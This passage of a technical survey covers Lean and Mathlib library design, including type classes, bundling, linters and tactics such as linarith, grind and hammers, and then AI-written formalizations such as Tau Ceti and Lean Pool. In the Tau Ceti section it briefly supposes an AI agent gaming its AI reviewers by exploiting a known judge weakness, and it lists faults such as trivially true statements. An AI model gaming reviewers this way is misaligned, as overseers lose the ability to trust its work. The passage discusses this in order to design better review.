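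The drawback of instances is that Lean has to search for one that fits, and when none does, it has to explore every possibility before it can give up. *The Lean Mathematical Library* (mathlib Community, 2019) counted 4,256 instances. *Lean Census* (Asher and Pellegrino, 2026) found about 27,000, or 10.7 percent of the declarations it measured in Mathlib.

A badly chosen instance can also make Lean search forever. A module is a collection of objects that we can add together and multiply by elements of a ring, as we can multiply vectors by numbers. If M is a module over R, then R is a ring. But if we register this fact as an instance, then whenever Lean needs to check that R is a ring, it will look for some unspecified module over R, and it may never stop. Mathlib avoids this problem by requiring authors to supply the ring before they can state that something is a module over it.

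### Bundled and unbundled structures

A group consists of a set, an operation and a proof that the operation obeys certain laws. A fully bundled definition packs all three into one object. A fully unbundled definition takes the set and the operation as inputs and states only the laws. Mathlib usually keeps the set separate and packs the operation with the laws, so Lean can start from the integers and look up their usual addition.

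Full unbundling would make `simp` repeatedly try lemmas where they don't apply. For example, a lemma about commutative operations would state that f(x, y) = f(y, x) for any commutative f, and almost any expression has the form f(x, y) for some f. If the operation is part of the structure, the lemma contains a recognizable symbol such as +, and `simp` can ignore expressions without it.

But too much bundling multiplies the number of classes. A library with four kinds of algebraic structure and three kinds of order needs 12 classes for ordered algebra if it bundles every combination. It can instead keep the structures and orders separate, combine the seven existing classes, and add a few that require the order and the algebra to be compatible.

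Mathlib used to have bundled classes such as `OrderedCommMonoid`, which combined a commutative operation and a compatible order on a set. Even when Lean needed only the operation, it searched through the ordered structures as well as the algebraic ones. Yuyang Zhao split up the bundled classes, so Lean now does three smaller searches and can cancel the others if one fails. Baanen and colleagues report that this cut type-class inference time by 20 percent and sped up Mathlib's compilation by 6 percent.

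Anne Baanen made a similar change to function-like classes. Mathlib bundles a structure-preserving function with the proof that it preserves the structure, so Lean needs an instance of the `FunLike` class to treat the bundle as a function. Classes for particular kinds of function used to extend `FunLike`. If something was not a function, Lean searched all of those classes before failing, and because some of them mention monoids, it searched the algebraic structures too. After the change, library authors supply `FunLike` separately, and a failed search ends much sooner. Type-class inference became 33 percent faster, and building Mathlib took 19 percent fewer processor instructions.

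The price is longer statements. An author who could once write `[OrderedCommMonoid M]` now has to write

```lean
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

Long lists of assumptions give a weak model more chances to leave something out. *Use and abuse of instance parameters in the Lean mathematical library* (2022) explains that long chains of classes produce such lists if every class takes all its predecessors as separate inputs. Mathlib therefore still bundles predecessors into a class where this doesn't slow Lean down too much.

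### Hiding a definition behind its lemmas

Mathlib constructs the real numbers from sequences of rational numbers that get closer and closer together. Outside a few files, proofs about real numbers use lemmas about arithmetic, order and limits instead of this construction, so contributors could replace the construction without breaking those proofs. *Abstraction boundaries and spec driven development in pure mathematics* (Commelin and Topaz, 2023) uses the term "abstraction boundary" for such a separation between how something works inside and how others use it.

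They describe how this helped the Liquid Tensor Experiment. The team had a working definition of Ext, a construction from algebra that takes two objects as input, but later found that it also needed Ext for sequences of objects. Changing the definition could break proofs that relied on its details, but proofs that used only the agreed lemmas could stay the same. The lemmas also let people divide the work. A contributor could state what Ext should do, leave the definition and proofs blank, and let others start using it immediately.

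Current AI systems don't always choose and prove those lemmas well. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) presents an expert review of a largely AI-written formalization that used sheaf cohomology, an advanced tool from geometry. Mathlib had defined sheaf cohomology but lacked a set of basic lemmas about it, so at first the agent went back to the definition every time it needed a fact. When the reviewer asked for a separate file of lemmas, the agent wrote one, and the rest of the proof improved substantially. But the agent added a lemma whenever a proof needed one, where a person would have looked for a few essential properties, so most of its lemmas were too specific to use elsewhere.

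PreCFSG's *Quality, Elegance, Discipline*, a set of guidelines for AI-written proofs, advises against defining trivial concepts, because each new definition needs its own lemmas.

A hidden definition can also block a rewrite. If the goal contains a hidden expression and a lemma contains the same expression written out, Lean may fail to match them. The library of proof advice in *CircuitProver* includes a reusable fix, which is to reveal only the part of the definition that the rewrite needs and then try again.

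### Linters

A linter is a program that checks code for violations of a project's rules. The kernel accepts a lemma that `simp` can never use, so Mathlib has a linter that runs `simp` on the lemma's left side and checks whether other lemmas change it first. Other linters look for missing docstrings and for instances that Lean could never apply.

Mathlib's `flexible` linter deals with brittle proofs such as this one:

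```lean
simp at h
rw [hx] at h
```

The first line simplifies an assumption `h` using whatever simplification lemmas the library contains. The second uses an equation `hx` to replace one expression in `h`. If somebody later adds a lemma that lets `simp` simplify `h` further, that expression may disappear, and the second line will then fail.

The linter follows each assumption and goal through the proof. It warns the author when a rigid tactic, such as `rw`, acts on something that an unpredictable tactic, such as `simp`, has changed. It makes an exception for tactics such as `ring`, which can handle many inputs but put their results in a predictable form. The author can usually fix the problem by writing out what `h` should be after simplification, which makes the proof longer but less likely to break.

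In 2025, Mathlib had 36 linters that check code as people write it, including ten from the packages it depends on, and 17 that check finished declarations. Linters give immediate, specific feedback, so they should suit AI provers well. But they can't check whether a definition is the right one or a lemma is worth having, so Mathlib still relies on human reviewers for that.

### Design choices in Isabelle and Mathematical Components

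Isabelle's users organized mathematics with type classes before Lean existed. But an Isabelle type class can describe only one type, so a module over an arbitrary ring, which involves two types, needs a separate mechanism called a locale. Lean allows empty types, so many Mathlib theorems need an instance showing that a type has at least one element. An Isabelle prover doesn't have to supply one because Isabelle doesn't allow empty types. Isabelle has linters too, but its Archive of Formal Proofs enforces them only for new submissions.

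Rocq's Mathematical Components library bundles its structures fully. It uses canonical structures instead of type classes, and Rocq uses these to choose the bundled structure for a particular type or operation. The library also defines many properties as calculations that return true or false, so Rocq can prove that 1,024 is even by running a calculation, without searching for lemmas. The drawback is that most properties have two versions, one for calculating and one for reasoning, and a lemma that connects them. Mathlib has one version and uses a type class to find a way to calculate it when one exists.

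### Whether better design helps AI provers

A library written for people's convenience can be inconvenient for programs. People write short names such as `mod_self` and let Lean work out which lemma they mean. *LeanDojo* (2023), an early toolkit for AI provers, had to modify Lean to record the full names, because the text of a proof didn't contain enough information to identify the lemmas. People may also prefer to write `x > 0` where `0 < x` suits programs better, or to state one assumption where three would make Lean faster.

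Other choices help both people and models. Mathlib lets users omit many inputs that Lean can infer, which makes proofs shorter to read and to write. In Asher and Pellegrino's comparison, 23 percent of Mathlib's theorems require users to supply three or more inputs, compared with 44 to 54 percent in four AI-written libraries. Instances also make up a smaller share of declarations in those libraries (0.8 to 3.2 percent), and 14 to 37 percent of their declarations are private, which means other files can't use them. One of the four is Tau Ceti, whose developers say they are building it for reuse and generality. The AI-written libraries therefore seem harder to build on, but Asher and Pellegrino didn't test whether provers do worse with them.

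The closest experiment to such a test is the one by Taylor and colleagues described earlier, which restated Tao's exercises with Mathlib's definitions. When an exercise needed no definitions of its own, provers solved about two thirds of either version. When it needed ten or more, they solved 53 percent of the Mathlib versions but only 6 percent of Tao's. The choice of definitions can therefore matter a lot to a weak prover, but we can't conclude that Mathlib's are better designed, because the provers had trained on Mathlib and the two versions came with different lemmas.

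*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) has a useful method for separating these effects. Its agents get the same statement and definitions, in files they can't change, either with or without access to a library. Researchers could compare two designs of one library in the same way, provided that both versions contained the same mathematics and the provers had not trained on either. None of the experiments described here has done this, so the case for most of these design choices rests on faster compilation and the experience of library maintainers.

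## Putting expertise into tactics and decision procedures

Once an expert writes a method as a tactic, anyone can run it by typing one word. The tactic adds only one option to the prover's list, however many problems the tactic can solve. In the earlier example, a prover with 10 choices at each of 12 steps had 10¹² possible paths. If one tactic can finish the last eight steps, the prover has to find only the first four steps and the call to the tactic. Adding the tactic gives the prover 11 choices at each of those five steps, or 161,051 paths.

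In *From Decision Procedures to Proof Automation in Lean*, de Moura (2026) makes a similar case for AI provers and compares tactics to calculators. A model could do the arithmetic itself, but a tactic does it faster and doesn't make mistakes.

### Rewriting and algebra

Most of the expertise in the simplifier, `simp`, is in its rewriting rules. Mathlib's contributors have marked 40,223 declarations for it to use, or 17 percent of those that Li and colleagues found in the source files. The user doesn't have to name them. Trying 40,000 rules one at a time would be slow, so Lean indexes them by the shape of the expressions they apply to, and `simp` tries only the few that might fit.

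The tactic `ring` proves equations by algebra. It multiplies out both sides, puts the terms in a standard order, and compares the results. De Moura uses it to prove that the sum of two odd numbers, 2k + 1 and 2l + 1, is even. The author has to supply a number whose double is the sum, and k + l + 1 is the right one. `ring` then confirms that

(2k + 1) + (2l + 1) = 2(k + l + 1)

because both sides become 2k + 2l + 2. If the author supplies k + l instead, the right side becomes 2k + 2l, and `ring` fails. The idea still has to come from a person or a model, but the algebra doesn't. `ring` knows only the general laws of algebra, so it can't use an assumption such as x² = 2.

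### Linear arithmetic

A decision procedure settles every statement of a fixed kind. According to Mathlib's documentation, `linarith` is a decision procedure for linear inequalities over number systems such as the real numbers, where there is always another number between any two. Here is an example:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : 2*x + y ≤ 7) (h₂ : x + 3*y ≤ 11) :
    x + y ≤ 5 := by
  linarith
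```

`linarith` starts by assuming that the goal is false, so x + y > 5. It then moves everything to one side:

- 2x + y − 7 ≤ 0
- x + 3y − 11 ≤ 0
- 5 − x − y < 0

Next, it looks for multipliers that make everything cancel. Here they are 2, 1 and 5:

2(2x + y − 7) + 1(x + 3y − 11) + 5(5 − x − y) = 0

The x coefficients add up to 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, the y coefficients to 2 + 3 − 5 = 0, and the constants to −14 − 11 + 25 = 0. But the first two products are at most 0 and the third is below 0, so their sum is below 0. This gives 0 < 0, a contradiction, so the goal is true.

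Finding the multipliers is a linear programming problem, which `linarith` can solve with the simplex algorithm. According to Mathlib's *Deriving a proof of false*, `linarith` turns the multipliers into a proof by using a tactic, typically `ring`, to prove that the weighted sum equals 0, and separately proving that it is less than 0. The search for multipliers therefore doesn't need to be trusted, because wrong multipliers would make `ring` fail.

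We can also prove the same goal from named lemmas:

```lean
example (x y : ℝ) (h₁ : 2*x + y ≤ 7) (h₂ : x + 3*y ≤ 11) :
    x + y ≤ 5 := by
  have h₃ := mul_le_mul_of_nonneg_left h₁ (zero_le_two : (0:ℝ) ≤ 2)
  have h₄ := add_le_add h₃ h₂
  have e₁ : 2*(2*x + y) + (x + 3*y) = 5*(x + y) := by ring
  have e₂ : (2:ℝ)*7 + 11 = 5*5 := by norm_num
  rw [e₁, e₂] at h₄
  exact le_of_mul_le_mul_left h₄ (by norm_num)
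```

This proof doubles the first inequality, adds the second, and divides by 5. Whoever writes it has to work out the multipliers, find the right lemmas, and supply their conditions in the right order, and a weak model could fail at any of these steps. Even this version leaves the algebra to the tactic `ring` and the arithmetic to the tactic `norm_num`.

Linear inequalities are easy to misjudge by eye. One of de Moura's slides presents `linarith` as proving x + 2y + z ≤ x + 8 from x + y ≥ 3, y + z ≤ 5 and x ≥ 0. But x = 0, y = 100 and z = −95 satisfy all three hypotheses and make the conclusion false, so Lean would reject the proof.

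For integers and natural numbers, Lean has another tactic, `omega`. No integer x satisfies 1 ≤ 3x ≤ 2, but the fraction ½ does, so multipliers alone can't produce a contradiction. `omega` can also round, which turns 3x ≥ 1 into x ≥ 1 and 3x ≤ 2 into x ≤ 0, and these contradict each other. It also handles Lean's subtraction of natural numbers, which stops at 0.

### General search

Some tactics, such as `aesop`, combine many methods and search for a proof. `aesop` keeps a tree of goals. It applies a rule to a goal, adds whatever remains to be proved as new branches, and continues with the most promising branch. Users can add their own rules.

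`grind` borrows its methods from SMT solvers, programs that combine logical search with special methods for arithmetic and other subjects. The Lean Language Reference's *The grind tactic* compares it to several engines sharing a whiteboard, where each engine reads the known facts and adds new ones. Suppose a library author has marked the lemma f(g(x)) = x for `grind`, and we want to prove b = c from f(a) = b and a = g(c):

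1. `grind` assumes that b ≠ c and looks for a contradiction.
2. It groups a with g(c), and f(a) with b, because they are equal.
3. Since a equals g(c), f(a) must equal f(g(c)).
4. That expression matches the marked lemma, so `grind` adds the fact f(g(c)) = c.
5. Now b = f(a) = f(g(c)) = c, which contradicts the first step.

De Moura's most impressive example is a program that simplifies nested if-then-else expressions. The task is to prove that the result has four properties and the same meaning as the original. One earlier Lean solution took about 300 lines, while the new proof is a single line that splits the problem into cases and calls `grind` on each. The same line still works if the program stores its data in a different structure, because the relevant lemmas for both structures are already marked in Lean's standard library. Much of the expertise is therefore in the marked lemmas rather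 than in `grind`. Someone who can't write a search algorithm can still extend `grind` by marking a lemma.

### Checking answers from outside solvers

Programs outside Lean are often much better at search, and Lean can use them without trusting them. For example, a fast routine might count the 1s in a 32-bit number with shifts and masks. Proving it correct means showing that it agrees with a simple loop on all 4.3 billion inputs. The tactic `bv_decide` turns each bit into a true-or-false variable and uses a SAT solver, a program for Boolean problems, to search for an input on which the two disagree. If none exists, the solver produces a certificate, which is a list of statements ending in a contradiction. Each statement comes with a hint about which earlier ones it follows from.

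A checker written and proved correct in Lean then verifies the certificate, so a bug in the solver can't produce a false theorem. Because the checker usually runs as compiled code for speed, these proofs also rely on Lean's compiler being correct. If users save the certificate, later builds repeat only the check, not the search.

Hammers do something similar for a wider range of goals. A hammer picks lemmas from the library, translates them and the goal into the language of an outside prover, and rebuilds any proof that the prover finds. Isabelle's Sledgehammer was the first, and CoqHammer does the same for Rocq. *Premise Selection for a Lean Hammer* (Zhu, Clune and colleagues, 2025) presents LeanHammer, the first general hammer for Lean. LeanHammer tries `aesop` first and then sends goals to the outside prover Zipperposition, which reports the lemmas it used. Duper, a weaker prover that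 produces Lean proofs, then searches again with only those lemmas. Zhu and colleagues found that Duper rarely fails once Zipperposition has succeeded.

A hammer can also replay the outside proof step by step. In *Hammering with Vampire in Lean*, Bodingbauer and Kovács (2026) replay proofs from the prover Vampire. Vampire normally reorders parts of a statement without recording the change, so they modified it to output the missing details. *Lean-SMT* (2025) replays proofs from the SMT solver cvc5 and justifies each step with a Lean theorem, a tactic or a verified program.

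Rebuilding proofs reduces coverage only slightly. *crush* (He, Zhang and Gupta, 2026) tested a tactic that uses both methods. Of 754 statements, most from verifying programs and distributed protocols, `crush` settled 709 when it trusted the solver and 693 when it had to produce a proof for the kernel. In 431 cases the solver couldn't write a certificate, for instance because the problem involved arrays, but searching again with the relevant facts usually produced a proof.

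Without rebuilding, users would also have to trust the translation. `crush` lets them define how the solver interprets their own concepts, but doesn't check that the interpretation is right. CoqHammer's translation takes shortcuts that can make a false statement look provable, and only the rebuilding stage rules this out. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a large collaboration on algebraic laws, likewise rebuilt proofs in Lean from certificates produced by outside provers.

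### How much work tactics do

Li and colleagues counted 325,454 tactic calls in 79,910 Mathlib proofs, about four per proof. The most common were `rw`, which rewrites with a lemma that the user names (16.9 percent), `simp` (11.2 percent) and `exact` (10.4 percent). People who write Mathlib proofs therefore still choose many lemmas themselves. By de Moura's count, `grind` appeared about 3,400 times in Mathlib in early 2026, roughly 1 percent of the calls, and its use shortened code by an average of 28 percent.

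Lean repeats these searches whenever it recompiles a file. Baanen and colleagues report that `simp` takes about 14 percent of Mathlib's compile time and all other tactics together take 7 percent. Based on these figures and the number of calls, an average call to `simp` seems to take about 16 times as long as an average call to another tactic. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different versions of Mathlib and other tactics can call `simp` too.

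The table shows how much tactics and hammers can prove without a language model writing any of the proof.

| Problems | Tool | Lemmas supplied | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196,083 Mathlib theorems | Vampire-Hammer | Those in the original proof | 49% |
| 196,083 Mathlib theorems | Six tools combined | Those in the original proof | 64% |
| 500 Mathlib theorems | LeanHammer | None | 17% |
| 500 Mathlib theorems | LeanHammer | Chosen by a small model | 33% |
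| 500 Mathlib theorems | LeanHammer | Those in the original proof | 43% |
| 754 verification statements | `grind` | Not specified | 85% |
| 754 verification statements | `crush` | Not specified | 92% |

The first two rows come from Bodingbauer and Kovács, who gave each tool ten seconds per theorem. Vampire-Hammer proved 21,158 theorems that none of the other five tools could prove in that time. But the tools received the lemmas used in the original proof, and finding those is often the hard part. They could also use rules that Mathlib's contributors had already marked, and sometimes an earlier theorem was equivalent to the one they had to prove. The results therefore show what automation can do with the help of a good library.

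The figures from Zhu and colleagues are better evidence of what a small model can contribute. Their selector has 82 million parameters, which is tiny compared with a typical language model, and it only chooses lemmas. It nearly doubled LeanHammer's success rate, from 17 to 33 percent. A perfect choice of lemmas would have brought it to 43 percent, so the tactics and provers themselves were responsible for most of the remaining failures. (A later section covers how such selectors work.)

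The selector helped less outside Mathlib. On problems from six other Lean projects, LeanHammer proved an average of 15 percent without lemmas, 21 percent with the selector and 26 percent with the lemmas from the original proofs. It proved nothing from the Carleson project, and only 7 percent when given the original lemmas, so advanced analysis evidently needs more than general automation and the right lemmas.

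We can measure more directly how much tactics help a weaker prover by giving a proof-writing model the same problems with and without them. The 2022 system Thor let a language model, small by today's standards, hand proof steps to Sledgehammer, which raised the model's success rate on a set of Isabelle theorems from 39 to 57 percent. Current models are much stronger, so the gain today could be quite different.

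### Where tactics fail

Each decision procedure covers only one kind of problem. `linarith` can't multiply two unknowns together, although a variant called `nlinarith` handles some simple products. `linarith` also doesn't split conditions such as x ≠ 0 into positive and negative cases, because the number of combinations grows too quickly, according to the documentation of mathlib3, the library's Lean 3 version. Ten such conditions would give 1,024 combinations. Zhu and colleagues found that LeanHammer often failed on problems that needed induction or arithmetic, or that it couldn't translate for the outside prover.

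General search has less predictable gaps. In November 2025, a user found that `grind` could prove 2ε > 0 from ε > 0 but not ε/2 > 0, and a developer replied that a recent update had probably fixed this. When a tactic improves, everyone who uses it benefits without learning anything new, which is harder to achieve with a lemma.

Search can also fail because of one bad choice. When `grind` gets stuck, it picks a fact and considers the possible cases separately, such as x = 0 and x ≠ 0. In *Learned Interventions Inside Lean 4's grind*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) examined 675 such choices that led to a timeout. In 97 of them, or 14 percent, `grind` would have finished the proof if it had made a different choice available at that point. Four methods of predicting the better choice succeeded in 30 to 53 percent of these cases, while picking an alternative at random worked 57 percent of the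 time.

Briefly trying each option worked better. On 44 theorems, ordinary `grind` proved 39. A version that always tried the options first proved the other five but lost two that ordinary `grind` had proved. Wang and colleagues therefore ran this version only after ordinary `grind` had failed, and proved all 44. Any change to a search tactic carries the same risk of breaking proofs that already work.

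Authors can protect a proof by recording what the search found. `simp?` lists the lemmas that `simp` used, so the author can restrict the call to those, and `grind?` produces a script of the steps. However, Baanen and colleagues point out that when the default rules change, contributors have to update each restricted `simp` call separately, while unrestricted calls pick up the change automatically.

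Powerful tactics can also be needlessly slow. Baanen and colleagues found that they could almost always replace some tactics based on `aesop` with ones that follow a simpler strategy, which noticeably reduced running time. In the largest of He and colleagues' test sets, `grind` averaged 26 milliseconds and `crush` averaged 461 on the program-verification statements that both proved. An AI prover that tries thousands of steps would do better to call the faster tactic first.

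### Who can write a tactic

Writing a new tactic requires knowledge of both the algorithm and Lean's internals. To replay proofs from one solver, He et al. wrote 1,053 lines of translation rules and supporting lemmas, including 55 rules, and these still don't cover everything the solver can do. The work is worthwhile because so many proofs can use the finished tactic, but few people can do it.

AI systems already help build useful tactics. Bodingbauer and Kovács used GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 to implement and refine parts of Vampire-Hammer, which then proved thousands of theorems that the other tools missed. But the researchers don't report how much of the code the models wrote, and the method builds on years of human work on Vampire and on translating Lean. The result is therefore weaker evidence that a model could design a good tactic on its own.

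Writing tactics suits AI partly because developers can run each new version on thousands of existing theorems and count how many it proves. The kernel rejects faulty proofs, so the count is hard to inflate with them. A tactic could still do well on Mathlib and badly elsewhere, so developers should also test it on projects the model has never seen.

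## Having frontier AI systems write the library

Developers can score a new tactic by counting the theorems it proves. Definitions and lemmas are harder to judge, because the kernel may accept every proof in a library that still doesn't help prove the next theorem. In 2026, frontier AI systems wrote several times as much formal mathematics as Mathlib, the Mizar library and the Archive of Formal Proofs contain together, but mostly to prove particular results.

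### The scale reached in 2026

Asher (2026) reports in *Formalize everything, now!* that an internal Claude model at Anthropic wrote a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days in August. The proof has about 13 million lines, five times as many as Mathlib, and people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem. Axiom released its Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups on October 27, according to its paper *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

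OpenAI's release the same month is even larger. Aryal puts it at 26 million lines of Lean code, although Xena notes that only about 45 percent of the papers came with Lean code. In November, Axiom released 16 million lines covering the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages.

Individual mathematicians can now do this too. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that he and his collaborators formalized a theorem of Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines. Formalizing a 145-page paper he had written with a colleague took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines.

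The formalizations of that paper and the Stacks Project both run to around 2,000 lines of Lean per page of the original text. Some of this is background that the original took for granted, but the length is a problem for the strategy because a weaker prover has to search through whatever the stronger model wrote.

### Proofs that are hard to build on

A library needs general versions of lemmas that a single proof may use only in special cases. Asher explains that the Fermat code proves its prerequisites only in the special cases it needs, so the next number theory project can't simply cite them. Anthropic itself describes the code as much longer than necessary and unsuitable for Mathlib in its present form. The code also takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as all of Mathlib.

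Formalizing missing background can take far more work than formalizing the new mathematics. In May 2026, OpenAI disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The new argument is short but relies on class field theory, a part of number theory that Mathlib lacked. One formalization assumed two results from that theory and took about 33,000 lines. The complete version took 1.2 million. A shared library with class field theory would have saved most of that work. But as Asher points out, the unit distance, Fermat and sphere-packing projects each built their own background in incompatible forms.

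The sphere-packing project is the clearest case of a failed attempt to reuse AI-written code. A team was formalizing Maryna Viazovska's proof of the densest way to pack spheres in eight dimensions when Math Inc. produced a complete AI-written version in February 2026. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard et al., 2026) reports that the team tried to clean up the AI's code, found this more trouble than it was worth, and threw it away. They then wrote the proof properly, still with plenty of help from AI. Hariharan, a member of the team, calls this kind of work "canonising a verification" in the talk *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation* (2026).

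One failed clean-up doesn't prove that AI-written code can't be repaired, particularly since this team already had its own design. *Lean Pool* (Ilin, 2026) describes an archive that AI agents maintain, where contributors added reusable interfaces to OpenAI's formalization of its Navier–Stokes result. The change slowed compilation by only about 1 percent. The evidence would be stronger if other projects had then used those interfaces.

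Axiom designed its Stacks Project code for reuse, and contrasts it with its code for the classification of finite simple groups, which is organized around a single theorem. Human mathematicians had spent two decades arranging the Stacks Project text so that every result has a permanent tag and cites the results it depends on. Axiom's agents kept those tags, so someone who knows a result in the text can find its Lean version. This makes reuse plausible, but so far the case for it rests on Axiom's description of the design. If others do reuse the code, much of the credit will belong to the people who organized the text.

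### How well AI-written proofs share their parts

Aryal measured how much of the repetition in a proof its author removes. The method has three steps:

1. Replace every intermediate claim with its own proof, so that nothing is shared.
2. Have a program find the repeated pieces and name each one that saves more space than naming it costs.
3. Compare the saving from the author's own claims with the saving that the program found.

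Suppose an expanded proof has 100 steps, including three copies of a 20-step argument and two copies of a 10-step argument. Naming the longer argument saves 2 × 20 − 4 = 36 steps by the earlier formula for shared claims, and naming the shorter one saves 10 − 3 = 7. The program names both, which shortens the proof to 57 steps.

Aryal measures savings on a logarithmic scale, where halving a proof's length counts as 1. Naming only the longer argument would save log₂(100/64) = 0.64 out of a possible log₂(100/57) = 0.81, or 79 percent of the possible savings, while naming only the shorter one would save 13 percent.

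The table gives the share of the available saving that each group of authors achieved. The human research projects are the formalization of Carleson's theorem and the one about turning a sphere inside out. Their authors, like the AI systems, were aiming at a particular result.

| Collection | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
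| OpenAI's release (96 projects) | 31% | 55% |
| Math Inc.'s sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The last column is the fairer comparison. Tactics such as `ring` write long, repetitive records into a proof, and an author can't name the pieces inside them. Twenty-one percent of OpenAI's proofs call such tactics, compared with 4 percent of Mathlib's. A clear gap remains without these tactics, and Mathlib's careful polishing doesn't explain it, because the human research projects score almost as well. Forty percent of OpenAI's proofs would also be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 26 percent in the human research projects and 13 percent in Mathlib.

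However, the measure misses two kinds of sharing that are essential to a library, because it scores each proof separately and counts only exact repeats. If the proofs of ten theorems each contain the same 20-step argument once, none of the proofs is penalized, although a good library would turn the argument into a lemma. The measure also misses a general lemma that a proof applies to three different numbers, because the three expanded copies are not identical.

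Aryal's rougher measurement of sharing between proofs, mentioned earlier for Mathlib, also covers OpenAI's release. Writing out a project's own lemmas wherever it cites them would make the median OpenAI project about 2.8 times as large, compared with 2.1 times for Mathlib. OpenAI's projects seem to save at least as much by citing their lemmas, though the difference could be chance. The study is good evidence that AI-written proofs are untidy inside, but the untidiness is mostly minor, since adding the sharing that authors missed could halve only 1.1 percent of OpenAI's proofs. The study provides little evidence on whether the lemmas would help anyone else.

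### Whether AI authors repeat existing work

In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) examined reuse between proofs. They had AI agents formalize a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject that Mathlib barely covers. They then audited the result alongside the output of two earlier systems. RepoProver had used thousands of agents to formalize a graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, and M2F had formalized hundreds of pages of analysis.

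The researchers looked for duplicates of Mathlib by running a tactic that tries to prove a statement from a single existing theorem. It succeeded for 2 percent of the proofs in their own project, 4 percent of RepoProver's and 5 percent of M2F's, so the agents rarely proved something that Mathlib already had in nearly the same form. The test would miss a duplicate that used a new definition of an old concept, which is arguably the worse kind.

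The audit also checked whether agents reused results from their own project. When the textbook derived one result from another, the Lean proof cited the earlier result in 16 of 33 cases (48 percent) in the numerical project and 1,164 of 2,557 (46 percent) in RepoProver's. Meek and colleagues examined 30 of the missing citations. In 24 of them the proof used a Mathlib lemma instead, in two the proof didn't need the result the textbook referred to, and in only four had the agents proved the result by a separate route. If that sample is typical, agents took a separate route for about 7 percent of the results they could have cited.

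Lack of generality may be a bigger obstacle to reuse. One theorem in the numerical textbook covers matrices of every size, but the agents proved it only for sizes 1 to 7, as seven separate theorems, so an 8 × 8 matrix would need a new proof. The agents also finished only 84 of the book's 175 statements. They ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models are more capable, so a repeat of the audit with those models might give better results.

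### Tau Ceti

Tau Ceti is an attempt to have AI systems write one coherent library under human direction. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative are incubating it with academic and industrial partners. The library covers foundational mathematics, roughly what one would expect graduate students at a specialist conference to know, and leaves recent research to other projects. Its developers want it to be correct and reusable, but leave the work of making mathematics clear and elegant to human-written libraries such as Mathlib.

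A contribution goes through six stages:

1. Mathematicians write a roadmap for an area, mostly in ordinary language with a little Lean, and other people review it.
2. An AI agent picks an item that nobody has claimed and submits a change of at most 3,000 new lines.
3. Programs check the code's style and documentation and run Mathlib's linters.
4. AI reviewers compare the change with rubrics that people have written, and approve it, ask for changes or block it.
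5. The agent revises the code or answers the comments, and can then get a new review.
6. A full build checks that everything still compiles and that no proof relies on an unapproved axiom.

People can report problems with the code but leave the fixes to AI. The reviewing models use adversarial rubrics to look for faults, including misformalizations, trivially true statements, and proofs that only move a difficulty elsewhere. Separate rubrics cover correctness, reuse, generality, naming and other qualities. The generality rubric should catch a theorem that an agent has split into separate versions for seven matrix sizes.

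It is not yet clear how well this review works. The developers have built prototypes in which people and AI models judge which reviews are better. An agent that keeps revising until its AI reviewers approve could also benefit from the weakness that Ospanov and colleagues found in their AI judge. The project has switched off automatic reviews for now, so people start them by hand.

Tau Ceti builds on the latest version of Mathlib and always defers to its design decisions. AI agents also update the library, and if Mathlib gains its own version of something in Tau Ceti, they can switch to Mathlib's. Mathlib's contributors may adapt material from Tau Ceti, but Tau Ceti won't submit any to Mathlib. Contributors to Tau Ceti generally pay for the AI they use to write code.

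The developers acknowledge that AI-written definitions can't be trusted at first. They hope to establish trust by auditing the definitions and proving many further theorems from them. Feng and colleagues' experience with a logic textbook, described earlier, suggests that proving further theorems won't be enough unless experts trace why proofs fail.

So far, Tau Ceti has produced a library that other projects can import, with audited snapshots and online documentation for every declaration. It has also contributed to a public registry where people announce what they plan to formalize, so that others can avoid duplicating the work. The library follows Mathlib's design decisions, but it was evidently still less convenient than Mathlib at the time of Asher and Pellegrino's comparison, described earlier. The number of outside proofs that cite its theorems would be a better measure of success.

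### Archives of separate projects

Other collections accept independent projects without requiring them to share definitions. The table compares two such collections, Lean Pool and the Palomar registry, with the integrated libraries.

| Collection | Who writes the code | Who reviews it | How the parts fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People, who must disclose AI use | People | One library |
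| Tau Ceti | AI | AI, using human-written rubrics | One library that follows Mathlib's design |
| Lean Pool | People and AI | Programs and AI, with maintainers overseeing | Separate projects that work with the same version of Mathlib |
| Palomar | People and AI | Programs and AI | Separate projects, each in a fixed version |

Even Lean Pool requires more than a proof that the kernel accepts. A project must completely formalize a known, named result, use only Lean's standard axioms and credit its authors. By September 2026, Lean Pool held 211 projects totaling 3.2 million lines. AI had written 102 of the projects, people had written 70, and the rest were mixed.

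Separate projects can still be useful to each other. A proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture in Lean Pool uses entropy material that was already in the archive, and Ilin cites an audit which found that research formalizations reused Lean Pool more than any other outside collection. This is encouraging for archives, but a third of Lean Pool's projects are entirely human-written, so it may not show that people reuse AI-written code. Users of an archive also have to reconcile any conflicting definitions themselves, whereas Tau Ceti's reviewers are supposed to prevent such conflicts.

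### Whether to formalize everything now

Asher argues that machines will soon produce more mathematics than people can read, and that machines can build only on what somebody has formalized. Each new result will need its background formalized too, as the unit distance result did, unless a single project does this once. He therefore supports Jared Duker Lichtman's proposal for a Mathematics Autoformalization Project, which Lichtman compares to the Human Genome Project. It would define each concept once, prove each result once and link every formal statement to its informal source. Lichtman estimates that formalizing all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean.

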